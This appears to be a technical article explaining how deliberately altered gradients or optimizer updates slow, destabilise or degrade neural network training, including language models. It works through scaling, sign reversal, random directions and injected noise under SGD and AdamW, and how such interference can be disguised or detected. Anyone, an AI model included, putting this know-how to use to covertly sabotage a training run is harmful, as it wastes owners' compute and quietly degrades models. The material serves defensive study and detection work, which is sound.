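# Sabotage of neural network training through the optimizer: how altered gradients slow or derail learning, and how to detect it

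## How an optimizer turns gradients into updates

Optimizer sabotage means deliberately altering gradients or parameter updates while a neural network trains, so that the network learns more slowly, becomes unstable or ends up worse than it should. The optimizer is the part of a training program that sets the direction and size of each parameter's change at each step. Because the model learns through these changes, someone who can alter the optimizer's code or its inputs can damage the model without touching its training data or architecture.

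### One training step

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, written together as a vector θ. Training starts from random parameter values and repeats a cycle. The program draws a batch, a small random sample of the training examples, and runs the model on it. It then computes the loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the correct ones. In a language model, for example, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next.

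Next the program works backwards through the network to compute the gradient, a vector containing the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. A positive entry means that raising that parameter slightly would raise the loss on this batch. The optimizer uses the gradient to compute the update, which the program adds to the parameters before moving on to the next batch. During a run, most people watch the loss curve, a plot of the loss against the number of steps.

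Each batch is a random sample, so its gradient is an estimate of the gradient over the whole dataset. Without sabotage, the estimate is correct on average but has some error at each step, sometimes a large one.

### The update rules: SGD, momentum and AdamW

The simplest optimizer is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Write gₜ for the gradient on the batch at step t, and ηₜ for the learning rate, the number that sets the size of the update. SGD moves the parameters against the gradient:

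θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − ηₜ gₜ

Plain SGD carries nothing over from one step to the next except the parameters and the step count. Momentum adds a memory. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, write it in a form that comes to this once their two learning-rate factors are merged into one:

mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + ηₜ gₜ
θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − mₜ

The vector m is a running sum of past gradients in which each step multiplies the old contributions by β₁, commonly 0.9. Random errors from different batches partly cancel in the sum, while slopes that persist add up. At β₁ = 0.9, m grows to ten times the plain SGD update if the gradient and learning rate stay constant. A false gradient also stays in the sum, and at the same β₁ it still has about half its original weight seven steps later.

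Adam, the ancestor of the optimizer that most large models use, keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square. All the operations below apply to each parameter separately:

mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ
vₜ = β₂ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ²
m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ)
θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − ηₜ ( m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε) + λ θₜ₋₁ )

The third line corrects for the fact that both averages start at zero. The constant ε only prevents division by zero; Loshchilov and Hutter list 10⁻⁸ as the default, with β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and a learning rate of 0.001. Dividing by √v̂ₜ makes update sizes similar across parameters, whether their gradients are typically large or tiny. At the first step, the ratio m̂/√v̂ is almost exactly +1 or −1 for every parameter with a nonzero gradient, so each of them moves by about the learning rate. If a saboteur multiplied every gradient since the start of training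 by ten, m̂ and √v̂ would both grow tenfold and the update would hardly change. Under Adam, altering the gradient can therefore have a very different effect from altering the update.

The last term, λθ, is weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero and tends to help the model on data outside its training set. Older implementations added λθ to the gradient instead. In plain SGD this is equivalent once λ is rescaled by the learning rate, but in Adam the division by √v̂ weakens the pull on parameters whose gradients have been large. Loshchilov and Hutter applied the decay separately from the gradient, as in the formula above, and reported a 15 per cent relative improvement in test error over Adam with the older method on image-classification tasks. Their version, AdamW, has become the default optimizer in many deep learning frameworks, according to *Mathematical Foundations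 of Deep Learning* (2026).

The same λ can produce different amounts of decay in different implementations. In Loshchilov and Hutter's algorithm, the schedule scales the decay but the base learning rate does not. The PyTorch library multiplies the decay by the full learning rate, as do *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) and the formula above. With a base rate of 0.001, the same λ therefore gives a decay a thousand times weaker in PyTorch. Published values of λ also differ. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* gives 0.01 as a frequent setting, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as typical for large language models. At λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.001, PyTorch's decay shrinks each parameter by one part in ten thousand per step.

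Between steps, AdamW has to store m, v and the step count t. The averages m and v add two numbers for every parameter, or 14 billion for a model with 7 billion parameters. A checkpoint, the saved copy of a run at one step, is incomplete without m, v and t because the parameters alone do not determine the next update. With β₂ = 0.999, a squared gradient takes nearly 700 steps to lose half its weight in v, so brief interference can distort updates well after it has stopped.

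### Schedules and clipping

Few training runs hold the learning rate constant. Large updates make fast progress early, but near a good solution they move the parameters back and forth, because the learning rate multiplies the random error in each batch gradient along with the rest of the gradient. This error sets a noise floor, a loss below which training cannot settle, and lowering the learning rate lowers that floor.

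A common choice is cosine annealing, which *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) gives as

ηₜ = η_min + ½ (η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(π T_cur / T))

Here T is the planned length of the schedule and T_cur is the number of steps so far. The rate starts at η_max, reaches the midpoint between η_max and η_min halfway through, and flattens out at η_min. Many runs begin with a short warm-up, in which the rate climbs from near zero. Loshchilov and Hutter compared a fixed rate, a rate that dropped at epochs 30, 60 and 80 of 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and cosine annealing. Cosine annealing gave clearly the best results, even with Adam, which already adapts the step for each parameter. The schedule therefore affects the quality of the final model, so tampering with it can harm that quality as well as slow training.

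Gradient clipping limits the effect of rare, very large gradients. The program computes the gradient norm ‖g‖, the length of the gradient vector, and if it exceeds a threshold c, multiplies the vector by c/‖g‖. With a threshold of 1, a gradient of norm 20 becomes one-twentieth as long and keeps its direction. Without clipping, one such gradient would inflate v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, and shrink later updates for hundreds of steps.

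Clipping limits only a gradient's length, so a gradient that points the wrong way still does so after clipping. It is usually applied before the optimizer, so it has no effect on changes that someone makes to the update afterwards. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), rates clipping as at best a partial mitigation against participants who send malicious updates in shared training, and says it usually reduces accuracy.

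### The descent inequality

How much can one update help or hurt? A short piece of calculus gives bounds that hold for any optimizer, honest or not.

Let L(θ) be the loss over the whole dataset and ∇L(θ) its gradient. Suppose L is smooth with constant M, meaning that the gradient cannot change faster than M times the distance moved: ‖∇L(x) − ∇L(y)‖ ≤ M‖x − y‖ for any two points x and y. A large M means a sharply curved loss. Now apply an update d. The change in loss is the slope along d, added up over the path from θ to θ + d:

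L(θ + d) = L(θ) + ∫₀¹ ∇L(θ + s d) · d ds

Replace the gradient at each point of the path by the gradient at the start. At a fraction s of the way the parameters have moved a distance s‖d‖, so the replacement changes the slope along d by at most M s‖d‖². The integral of s from 0 to 1 is ½, which gives

L(θ + d) ≤ L(θ) + ∇L(θ) · d + (M/2)‖d‖²

The first correction term, ∇L · d, equals ‖∇L‖ ‖d‖ cos φ, where φ is the angle between the gradient and the update. It is negative when the update points broadly downhill. The second term is never negative and grows with the square of the update's length. An update is certain to lower the loss if it points downhill and is shorter than 2‖∇L‖ |cos φ| / M. For SGD with an exact gradient, this condition reduces to a learning rate below 2/M.

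A saboteur can therefore harm training by turning the update away from the downhill direction or by giving it the wrong length. For an update at angle φ to the downhill direction, the guaranteed decrease in loss is ‖∇L‖² cos²φ / (2M) even with the best choice of length, where M is an upper bound on the loss's curvature. An update 60 degrees off therefore has a quarter of the guaranteed decrease of a perfectly aligned one.

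Breaking the conditions of the upper bound only removes a guarantee, so the upper bound alone cannot prove damage. The same argument also gives a lower bound, with a minus sign in front of M/2, which implies that an update must raise the loss if it points uphill and is short enough.

The one-parameter loss L(θ) = 2θ² illustrates this numerically. Here M = 4, and the inequality becomes an equality. At the starting point θ = 1, the loss is 2 and the gradient is 4.

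| SGD setting | First update | Loss after 1 step | Loss after 10 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| learning rate 0.01 | −0.04 | 1.84 | 0.88 |
| learning rate 0.25 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| learning rate 0.5 (= 2/M) | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| learning rate 0.6 | −2.4 | 3.92 | about 1,673 |
| learning rate 0.1, sign reversed | +0.4 | 3.92 | about 1,673 |

The losses in the last two rows are identical but have different causes, so the loss alone does not distinguish them. In one row, every update points downhill but overshoots, while in the other, every update has a modest length but points uphill.

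For real training the inequality needs one more ingredient, since the optimizer works from batch gradients. Put d = −ηg into it and average over random batches. If the batch gradient is right on average, the expected loss after the step is at most

L(θ) − η‖∇L‖² + η²(M/2) E‖g‖²

where E denotes the average over batches. If the batch gradient is off by b on average, a further term appears, −η ∇L · b, and it raises the bound whenever b points against the true gradient. Over a long run these terms behave very differently. More steps and a smaller learning rate can make the damage from random error as small as one likes, provided the error has bounded variance. They do not remove the damage from b. A persistent bias does not average out, however long the run.

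In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) changed only the order in which examples reached the model, not the data or the architecture. They found that a single epoch in a hostile order could slow learning or even erase all earlier progress.

In neural networks, no single modest M holds everywhere in parameter space, and the local curvature changes during training, so the inequality can't give a safe learning rate for a whole run. Updates from an untampered optimizer also sometimes fail the alignment test, so one bad step is weak evidence of sabotage. Momentum carries old gradients forward, weight decay pulls parameters towards zero regardless of the loss, and an unrepresentative batch can produce a step that increases the overall loss.

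### What counts as optimizer sabotage

Sabotage through the optimizer is any deliberate change to gradients or updates meant to make training slower, unstable or worse, whether the person responsible is an insider or the supplier of a compromised library. In data poisoning, the attacker instead corrupts the training examples or their labels, and an unaltered optimizer learns from them. A backdoor is meant to make the model behave normally until an input contains a chosen trigger, and then behave as the attacker wants.

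Security researchers use the term "availability attack" for an attack that makes a model generally worse. Vassilev and colleagues use it too, but their formal category is "availability breakdown", a disruption of other people's timely and reliable access to a system's outputs or functionality. They say availability poisoning, which falls within this category, causes "indiscriminate degradation" of the model on all samples, a description that fits optimizer sabotage well.

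The method is harder to place in their scheme. Their glossary includes modifying the training process under model poisoning, but it also defines model poisoning as working through control of the model's parameters. It lists control of the algorithm's source code as a separate capability. Their index of attacks has no entry for the optimizer, though they do describe defence against suppliers who might control the training code or its settings as an open problem.

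Optimizer sabotage can end in three ways, and the differences matter for cost and for the chance that anyone notices.

Sabotage that slows convergence wastes the victim's time and computing power, but the model would still reach the same quality if the run went on long enough. Updates that are too short have this effect, as in the first row of the table. A lasting bias or extra noise can instead produce a worse final model, because training settles at a higher loss than it would without sabotage. If training diverges, the loss climbs until the model is useless or the numbers overflow.

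In *(A)iSpy*, a study of malicious extensions to machine-learning software, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish "sabotage", which leaves a model one to three percentage points less accurate than it could have been, from "denial of service", which leaves it unusable. They argue that sabotage can do more damage because the victim spends the whole training budget and then blames bad settings or bad luck.

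Slower convergence often leads to a worse final model. A run usually has a fixed number of steps, and its schedule lowers the learning rate regardless of the model's progress. If sabotage wastes the steps with the highest rates, the later updates may be too small to make up for the lost progress. The owner could recover the lost quality by training for longer at a higher rate, but would first have to realise that something had gone wrong.

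## Changing the size of the updates

The simplest interference multiplies every update by a constant c without changing its direction. In plain SGD the update is −ηg, so this is the same as replacing the learning rate η with cη. Studies of badly chosen learning rates are therefore also evidence about this kind of sabotage.

### One parameter

Take the loss L(θ) = ½hθ², where h is the curvature. (Most papers write curvature as λ, which here already stands for weight decay.) The gradient is hθ and the minimum lies at θ = 0, so θ itself is the remaining error. One step of SGD with scaled updates gives

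θₜ = (1 − cηh) θₜ₋₁

Let h = 1 and η = 0.1. Without interference (c = 1), each step leaves 90% of the error, so the error halves about every 6.6 steps. At c = 0.1, each step leaves 99%, and halving takes about 69 steps. The parameter still reaches the minimum, but it takes about ten times as many steps.

Enlarging the updates has a less regular effect. At c = 10 the bracket is zero and a single step lands on the minimum. Between 10 and 20 the bracket is negative, so the parameter jumps over the minimum at every step but lands closer each time. At c = 20 the parameter bounces between the same two points, and above 20 it diverges, with the error growing by 10 per cent per step at c = 21.

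A saboteur who chose c = 10 would have helped the owner, because the original learning rate was ten times too small for this loss. The harm from a given factor therefore depends on how well the owner had tuned the run.

### Several curvatures

A network's loss curves by different amounts in different directions. In the simplest case it is a sum of terms ½hᵢθᵢ², and each θᵢ follows its own copy of the equation above. With η = 0.1 and three curvatures, the error halves in the following numbers of steps:

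| Curvature | c = 1 | c = 0.1 | c = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1 | 14 | never: grows 1.5-fold per step |
| 1 | 6.6 | 69 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 693 | 6,931 | 138 |

The sharpest direction limits how much the updates can be enlarged. Training diverges when the scaling factor c exceeds 2/(ηh_max), which is 4 here. At c = 5 the loss explodes, even though two of the three directions improve faster than before. The flattest direction determines how much shrinking the updates slows training. After 2,000 steps, 14 per cent of the error in that direction remains in an unaltered run, compared with 82 per cent at c = 0.1.

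### How far real networks follow the calculation

In a neural network, the curvature changes as the parameters move. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) explain that when the learning rate η of gradient descent exceeds 2/h_max, the loss usually rises and the parameters move to a flatter region where the same learning rate is stable. They also explain that at a constant learning rate, the largest curvature, h_max, tends to climb to about 2/η and then oscillate around that value, a state researchers call the edge of stability. They found this climb in language models of up to 7 billion parameters, using a curvature estimate that needs only five or six evaluations of the loss.

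If training is already at the edge of stability, the quadratic calculation predicts that even a slight enlargement of the updates will make it diverge. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, using language models of up to 787 million parameters. They froze the quadratic approximation at a checkpoint, removed the directions in which the loss curves downwards, and simulated training on what remained. In their illustrative run, the simulation was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual learning rate and diverged at 1.2 times, while real training stayed stable at all three. At most checkpoints, the simulation became unstable near 1.0 times the actual learning rate. The exceptions were checkpoints where the learning rate was very small, as after its final decay, or where the batches were small. Enlarging the updates by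 20 per cent may therefore do little to real training even when it makes the simulation diverge.

Curvature also adjusts when the step size changes mid-run. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) branched runs with different learning rates from a shared checkpoint. The runs used Muon, an optimizer that equalises the strength of a matrix update in its different directions. In a 130-million-parameter model, the measured curvature in all four branches approached a boundary inversely proportional to the learning rate. This suggests that a run with secretly shrunken updates would reach higher curvature than its logged learning rate implies.

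In the quadratic example, halving the updates doubles the training time. Language models seem less sensitive. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, trained models of 22 to 707 million parameters over a grid of learning rates. For the largest model, trained on 100 billion tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), a learning rate roughly half the best one raised the validation loss by 0.0066. They estimated that closing this gap would take 17 per cent more computation. They also found that the loss rose faster when the learning rate was too small than when it was too large.

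Multiplying the learning rate by a factor close to 1 adds very little to the final loss of a well-tuned run. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) fitted the final loss as a parabola in the logarithm of the learning rate, so the extra loss grows with the square of the distance from the best rate on that scale. However, these experiments used the altered rate throughout training and do not measure the effect of introducing a large factor halfway through.

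### A constant factor on the gradient or on the update

Adam's update hardly changes when every gradient grows by the same factor, because the division in Adam's update rule cancels the factor. Kingma and Ba pointed this out in *Adam* (2014), the paper that introduced the optimizer. *Unit Scaling* (2023) explains that for the factor to cancel exactly, it must be positive and the same at every step, and ε must be zero. The factor may differ between parameters. A factor applied to the finished update doesn't cancel, because it comes after the division.

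In the steady-state formulas in *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023), the typical length of an update depends on the average squared length of the gradient for SGD with momentum, but does not depend on the gradient's size for AdamW. AdamW moves a vector of C weights by about η√(C(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)) per step, which is 0.23η per weight at β₁ = 0.9.

The constant ε makes the cancellation incomplete when gradients are tiny. For a constant positive gradient g, Adam's step is η g/(g + ε). With ε = 10⁻⁸ and g = 10⁻⁶, the step is 99 per cent of its full size, η. If the gradient is a hundred times smaller, the step falls to 50 per cent of η, and if it is a thousand times smaller, the step falls to 9 per cent.

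Large models can reach this range without any interference. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023), typical gradient entries fell to around 10⁻⁸ in the largest model at the highest learning rate, and its updates shrank with them. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) proposes replacing the division with an arctangent function, which removes ε and restores the cancellation.

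Adam also cancels a scaling factor only when it applies to the whole gradient. Enlarging one part of a batch's gradient changes the total's direction as well as its size, turning it towards that part. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) studied training on data sources with very different numerical scales, using a loss that inflated the gradients of the large-scale sources. Under SGD, the inflated gradients risked divergence. Adam removed that risk, but the large-scale sources still dominated what the model learned first.

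Other optimizers discard more of the gradient's size. *Why $\beta_1 = \beta_2$ Is Dynamically Special in Adam* (Fernández-Hernández, Pérez-Corral and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them. One, signSGD, uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so multiplying the gradient by a positive factor has no effect, whether the factor is constant or appears suddenly. Lion instead takes the sign of a momentum term, so suddenly enlarging the gradient can still give new gradients too much weight relative to old ones. Neither optimizer protects against a factor applied to the final update.

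### A sudden change in gradient size

Suppose the gradient has been constant for a long time and then someone multiplies it by k. Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, derived how Adam responds when ε = 0. Counting the first altered step as n = 1, the size of the update relative to normal is

rₙ = (β₁ⁿ + k(1 − β₁ⁿ)) / √(β₂ⁿ + k²(1 − β₂ⁿ))

When the gradient changes, the numerator of Adam's update adapts within tens of steps at β₁ = 0.9, while the denominator takes thousands of steps at β₂ = 0.999. Until the denominator adapts, the update changes with the gradient.

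| Steps since the change | Gradient × 10 | Gradient × 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 0.42 |
| 17 | 5.2 (peak) | 0.25 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 0.16 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

Recovery from a decrease is much slower. After a tenfold increase, the new squared gradients are a hundred times the old ones and soon dominate the average. The old squares are a hundred times the new ones after a tenfold decrease, and take about 4,600 steps to decay to the same weight. Over the whole recovery, the updates fall short by a total of about 3,400 normal steps of movement. Multiplying the final update by 0.1 removes far more, 90,000 steps' worth over 100,000 steps.

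The peak of 5.2 exceeds the upper bound in the original analysis of Adam. Kingma and Ba gave that bound as (1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂) times the learning rate, which is 3.2 times the learning rate at these settings. This figure is right for a single huge gradient after a period of very small ones, but several large gradients in a row produce larger updates.

These effects depend heavily on β₂. Fernández-Hernández and colleagues note that some language models use 0.95. At that value, by the same formula, the tenfold increase never raises the update above about 1.1 times normal, and after the tenfold decrease the update recovers to 0.79 times normal within 100 steps. The same researchers show more generally that a slowly changing gradient alters Adam's update by a term that is proportional to the difference between the two memory lengths and disappears when the decay constants are equal. *The Hidden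 Ratio in Adam* (2026) also links equal constants to insensitivity to gradient scale.

Ellis and colleagues compared their formula with what happens in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and its training objective shifts whenever it collects new experience. Each shift raised the gradient norm by about 29 per cent under Adam, far less than tenfold. The formula accounted for the initial jump in update size but not for the quick fall that followed, because it holds the gradient constant and the actual gradient soon shrank.

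### Loss spikes without a saboteur

Adam's slowly changing denominator can also destabilise a run that nobody has sabotaged. In *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran Adam on ½θ², the one-parameter loss used above. Gradient descent is stable on this loss at any learning rate below 2, but Adam produced loss spikes at rates far below that.

As θ approaches zero, the gradients shrink, v shrinks with them, and the effective step η/√v̂ grows. At β₁ = 0.9, the steps become unstable once η/√v̂ exceeds 2(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁) = 38. Kalra and colleagues derive the same threshold for Adam, with a small correction for weight decay. The gradients then start to grow, which eventually raises v and shortens the steps, but v keeps falling at first because old values still dominate it. In one run with β₂ = 0.99, the instability began at step 782, and v did not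 start rising until step 845.

Bai and colleagues then trained a language model with 187 million parameters on 100 billion tokens. Training had several loss spikes at β₂ = 0.999 and fewer at smaller values. This matches the simple case well, but their proof covers only one parameter, and they accept that changes in curvature probably contribute in large models. Spikes in a suspicious run are hard to diagnose because a tampered gradient and ordinary Adam can both cause a spike by producing an update too large for the local curvature.

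### What gradient clipping stops

Clipping works well against enlargement that happens before it. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the unaltered gradient has a norm of 0.5. If a saboteur multiplies the gradient by ten, its norm becomes 5 and clipping reduces it to 1. SGD then takes a step twice the normal size instead of ten times. If the unaltered norm was already above the threshold, the enlargement has no effect. Clipping does not correct a gradient that has been shrunk, for example to a norm of 0.05, or any scaling applied after the clip.

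With Adam, clipping also protects the running averages. *SPAM* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports gradient entries up to 1,000 times their typical size in unsabotaged training of language models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters. By Adam's formulas, a single unclipped spike of that size in an otherwise constant gradient produces one update 3.2 times the normal size. The spike does more harm afterwards, because it inflates v, the running average of squared gradients, and so shrinks later updates. They are about 3 per cent of their normal size a hundred steps later, and still only about 5 per cent after a thousand.

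When Huang and colleagues set the spiked gradient entries to zero in a 60-million-parameter model, the finished model predicted text better, so the spikes had been harming training. Bai and colleagues, however, class some loss spikes in their experiments as neutral or benign.

Huang and colleagues' optimizer, SPAM, compares each squared gradient entry with its running average and scales down the outliers. This can catch unusual entries that a limit on the whole gradient's norm might let through. SPAM also resets its running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient at regular intervals. But the check runs inside the optimizer, so someone who can edit the optimizer can remove it.

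Ellis and colleagues report that reinforcement learning practitioners often use a larger ε, 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁸, to dampen sudden large gradients. But with a larger ε, gradients don't have to shrink as much before the updates shrink too.

### Weight decay when learning slows

Shrinking the whole AdamW update reduces both the gradient-based term and the weight decay. In PyTorch's implementation, this is equivalent to lowering the learning rate. If the interference suppresses only the gradient-based term, for example by making the gradients much smaller than ε, the weight decay continues at full strength.

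In the extreme case, the learning term is zero and each step multiplies every parameter by 1 − ηλ. With a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 0.1, each parameter shrinks to half its value after about 6,900 steps. This decay gradually erases what the model had learned, so the model gets worse.

With partial suppression the parameters shrink towards a smaller equilibrium. Yang and colleagues give the equilibrium length of a weight vector under AdamW as

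W = U √( (η/2λ) · (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁) )

where U is the length of the learning term before multiplication by η. A tenfold cut in U eventually makes the weights ten times smaller. For many weight matrices in a language model this matters less than it seems, because a later normalisation step removes their overall scale and only their direction affects the output. Learning speed in such a matrix depends on the relative step ηU/W, and at equilibrium U cancels out of it. The matrix ends up learning at its old relative speed.

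Recovery is slow. At the same settings, the relative step starts at 0.1 of normal and reaches 0.16 after 5,000 steps and 0.77 after 25,000. Adam's recovery from a tenfold decrease in the gradient follows nearly the same curve, but five times faster. At the smallest learning rate that Yang and colleagues consider, the time constant is 327,680 steps, which is longer than many entire training runs. If a factor of 0.1 also scales the weight decay, the relative step recovers only to 0.32 of normal, and ten times more slowly.

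The same mechanism weakens the effect of enlarging the updates. In a 64-million-parameter model trained with Adam and no weight decay, Yang and colleagues found that the validation loss hardly varied across a range of large learning rates. Larger steps made the weights grow, so the steps ended up nearly equal relative to the size of the weights. Weights with no later normalisation step lack this compensation, so a change in their length directly changes the model's output.

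## Changing the direction of the updates

An update of normal length still does harm if it points the wrong way. In the descent inequality, turning an update away from the downhill direction shrinks the term that lowers the loss but not the curvature term that offsets it. A saboteur can turn the update by reversing the gradient, replacing it with a random vector or adding random noise to it.

### Reversing the sign

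Reversing every gradient makes SGD climb the loss. Reversing a random fraction q of the gradients is milder. The update is then −ηg with probability 1 − q and +ηg with probability q, which averages to

(1 − q)(−ηg) + q(ηg) = −(1 − 2q) ηg

At q = 0.25, average progress is half its normal rate, because each reversed step takes the place of a normal step and requires another to undo it. At q = 0.5, average progress is zero, and above that the parameters move, on average, in a direction that increases the loss.

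The cost from curvature stays at full size. On the one-parameter loss ½hθ², a normal step multiplies θ by 1 − ηh and a reversed step multiplies it by 1 + ηh. Averaging the squares shows that each step multiplies the expected loss by

1 − 2(1 − 2q)ηh + (ηh)²

With h = 1 and η = 0.1, this factor is 0.81 without interference and 0.91 at q = 0.25, so the expected loss takes 7.3 steps to halve instead of 3.3. The largest stable learning rate also falls, from 2/h to 2(1 − 2q)/h.

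The factor 1 − 2q also appears in formal convergence results. *Stochastic gradient descent for streaming linear and rectified linear systems* (2024) gives bounds for an adversary who corrupts each measurement with probability p. These bounds contain 1 − 2p and require p to be below one half. If the corruption is random and symmetric, it changes the relevant sign only half the time, so the method tolerates any p below 1.

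Adam cancels a constant scaling of the gradient, but not random reversal. Squaring removes the sign, so reversal leaves v, the average of squared gradients, unchanged but shrinks m, the average gradient. For a constant gradient with β₁ = 0.9 and a reversal probability of q = 0.25, the update averages half its normal size, with a standard deviation of about a fifth of the normal size.

Someone could also flip the signs of individual gradient entries. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, flipped each entry with probability s, choosing new entries for every batch. This leaves the gradient's length unchanged, and in a large model the cosine similarity between the altered and original gradients is close to 1 − 2s. At s = 0.25, every update is about 60 degrees off. Nguyen and colleagues tracked a related statistic, the squared mean of the gradient's entries divided by their mean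 square. In theory it falls to (1 − 2s)² of its original value, which is 64 per cent at s = 0.1 and 16 per cent at s = 0.3. Three kinds of network with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters followed the prediction closely, except that one kept about twice the predicted value at s = 0.3. The experiments tested detection, so they do not show how much the flips reduce accuracy.

In work on distributed training, "sign-flipping" usually refers more narrowly to some machines sending the negative of their gradient, as in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020).

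### A random direction

In a space with very many dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction. To draw a random direction, take d independent normal numbers with variance 1 and divide the resulting vector by its length, which is about √d. Its component along the gradient is then a single normal number divided by about √d, as a short proof in *ConMeZO* (2025) shows. The average absolute value of such a number is √(2/π), so the typical alignment is

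E|cos φ| ≈ √(2/(πd))

In a model with a billion parameters, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and the gradient has an average absolute value of about 0.000025. Half of all random directions point slightly uphill, so the average gain is zero. Even if they all pointed downhill, about 40,000 random steps would be needed to match the gain from one step of the same length straight down the gradient.

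The legitimate "forward gradient" training method makes every random direction point downhill. It measures the slope of the loss along a random vector and multiplies the vector by that slope, which reverses any vector that would have led uphill. *Beyond Backpropagation* (Flügel, Coquelin and colleagues, 2024) derives the same alignment formula for this method. It reports that, with one random direction per step, the method struggled to minimise even a plain sum of squares as the number of parameters grew. A saboteur's random vector lacks the slope correction and does even worse.

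Replacing a fraction p of the updates with random ones of equal length cuts average progress to 1 − p of normal. Each random step therefore loses the progress of one normal step, half as much as a reversed step loses. A random step also raises the loss slightly on average, by half its squared length times the average curvature. Successive random steps are nearly perpendicular, so 10,000 of them move the parameters only about 100 step-lengths from where they began.

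Under Adam, the size of the random vectors makes little difference if they replace the gradient before it reaches the optimizer. v adjusts to their size, and dividing by √v restores updates of about 0.23η per parameter at β₁ = 0.9. With a learning rate of 0.001 and no weight decay, each parameter drifts randomly by about 0.1 in 10,000 steps, and the model learns nothing.

### Added noise and the noise floor

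Adding noise leaves the true gradient in place and hides it among random errors. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA*, work out the consequences for the loss ½hθ². Let the optimizer receive hθ + ξ, where ξ is a fresh random number at each step with mean zero and variance σ². SGD then gives

θₜ = (1 − ηh) θₜ₋₁ − η ξₜ

The first term shrinks the old error and the second adds a new one. The two are independent, so their variances add. Writing V for the variance of θ:

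Vₜ = (1 − ηh)² Vₜ₋₁ + η²σ²

If ηh lies between 0 and 2, V settles where the shrinkage and the new noise balance. Setting Vₜ = Vₜ₋₁ = V gives V = ησ²/(h(2 − ηh)). The average loss at that point is ½hV, which is the noise floor:

ησ² / (2(2 − ηh))

The average of θ is still multiplied by 1 − ηh at each step, whatever σ is. So under SGD, a noisy run learns at the normal speed at first, but its loss levels off too high. This floor grows with the square of the noise, so ten times the noise raises it a hundredfold. Injected noise with the same variance as the ordinary batch error doubles the floor, much as halving the batch size would.

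The same calculation shows that random sign reversal raises the final loss as well as slowing training. With gradient noise of variance σ², reversing a fraction q of the steps makes the loss floor ησ²/(2(2(1 − 2q) − ηh)). At h = 1, η = 0.1 and σ = 1, the floor rises from 0.026 with no reversals to 0.056 at q = 0.25. Halving the learning rate instead would slow the run about as much but lower the floor to 0.013.

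Lowering the learning rate weakens noise injected into the gradient, just as it weakens batch noise, but it does not weaken noise added directly to the parameters. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) gives the loss floor for such noise, with fixed variance ω², as ω²/(2η(2 − ηh)). This floor rises as the learning rate falls, because smaller steps correct each disturbance more slowly.

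| Learning rate (h = 1) | Floor, gradient noise σ = 1 | Floor, gradient noise σ = 10 | Floor, parameter noise ω = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.026 | 2.6 | 0.026 |
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A decaying schedule therefore removes much of the effect of gradient noise by the end of a run, even if the noise continues throughout. The timing of the decay matters because a lower learning rate also slows further learning. Hu and colleagues tested late decay on an image generator with about 675 million parameters, lowering the rate a hundredfold over 40,000 steps from five points in the same run. Image quality improved in four cases and fell slightly in the fifth. These runs contained only ordinary batch noise, whereas Rahaman and colleagues injected noise deliberately, but only late in training.

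Averaging the parameters over many steps also reduces the noise, without slowing the updates. Hu and colleagues give a formula for a running average with decay β. At β = 0.999 and η = 0.1, averaging cuts the variance to about 1 per cent of its original value in a direction of curvature 1, but only to half in a direction of curvature 0.01, where errors persist for hundreds of steps. They also show that averaging cannot correct a systematic offset, which noise can produce when the loss is steeper on one side of the minimum than the other.

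With many parameters, the total floor is the sum of the floors in each direction. When ηh is small, each direction contributes about ησ²/4 whatever its curvature, though flat directions take much longer to reach that level. *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) derives the general result for a loss with any mixture of curvatures. The derivation assumes only that the noise settles to a finite variance, not that it is normally distributed.

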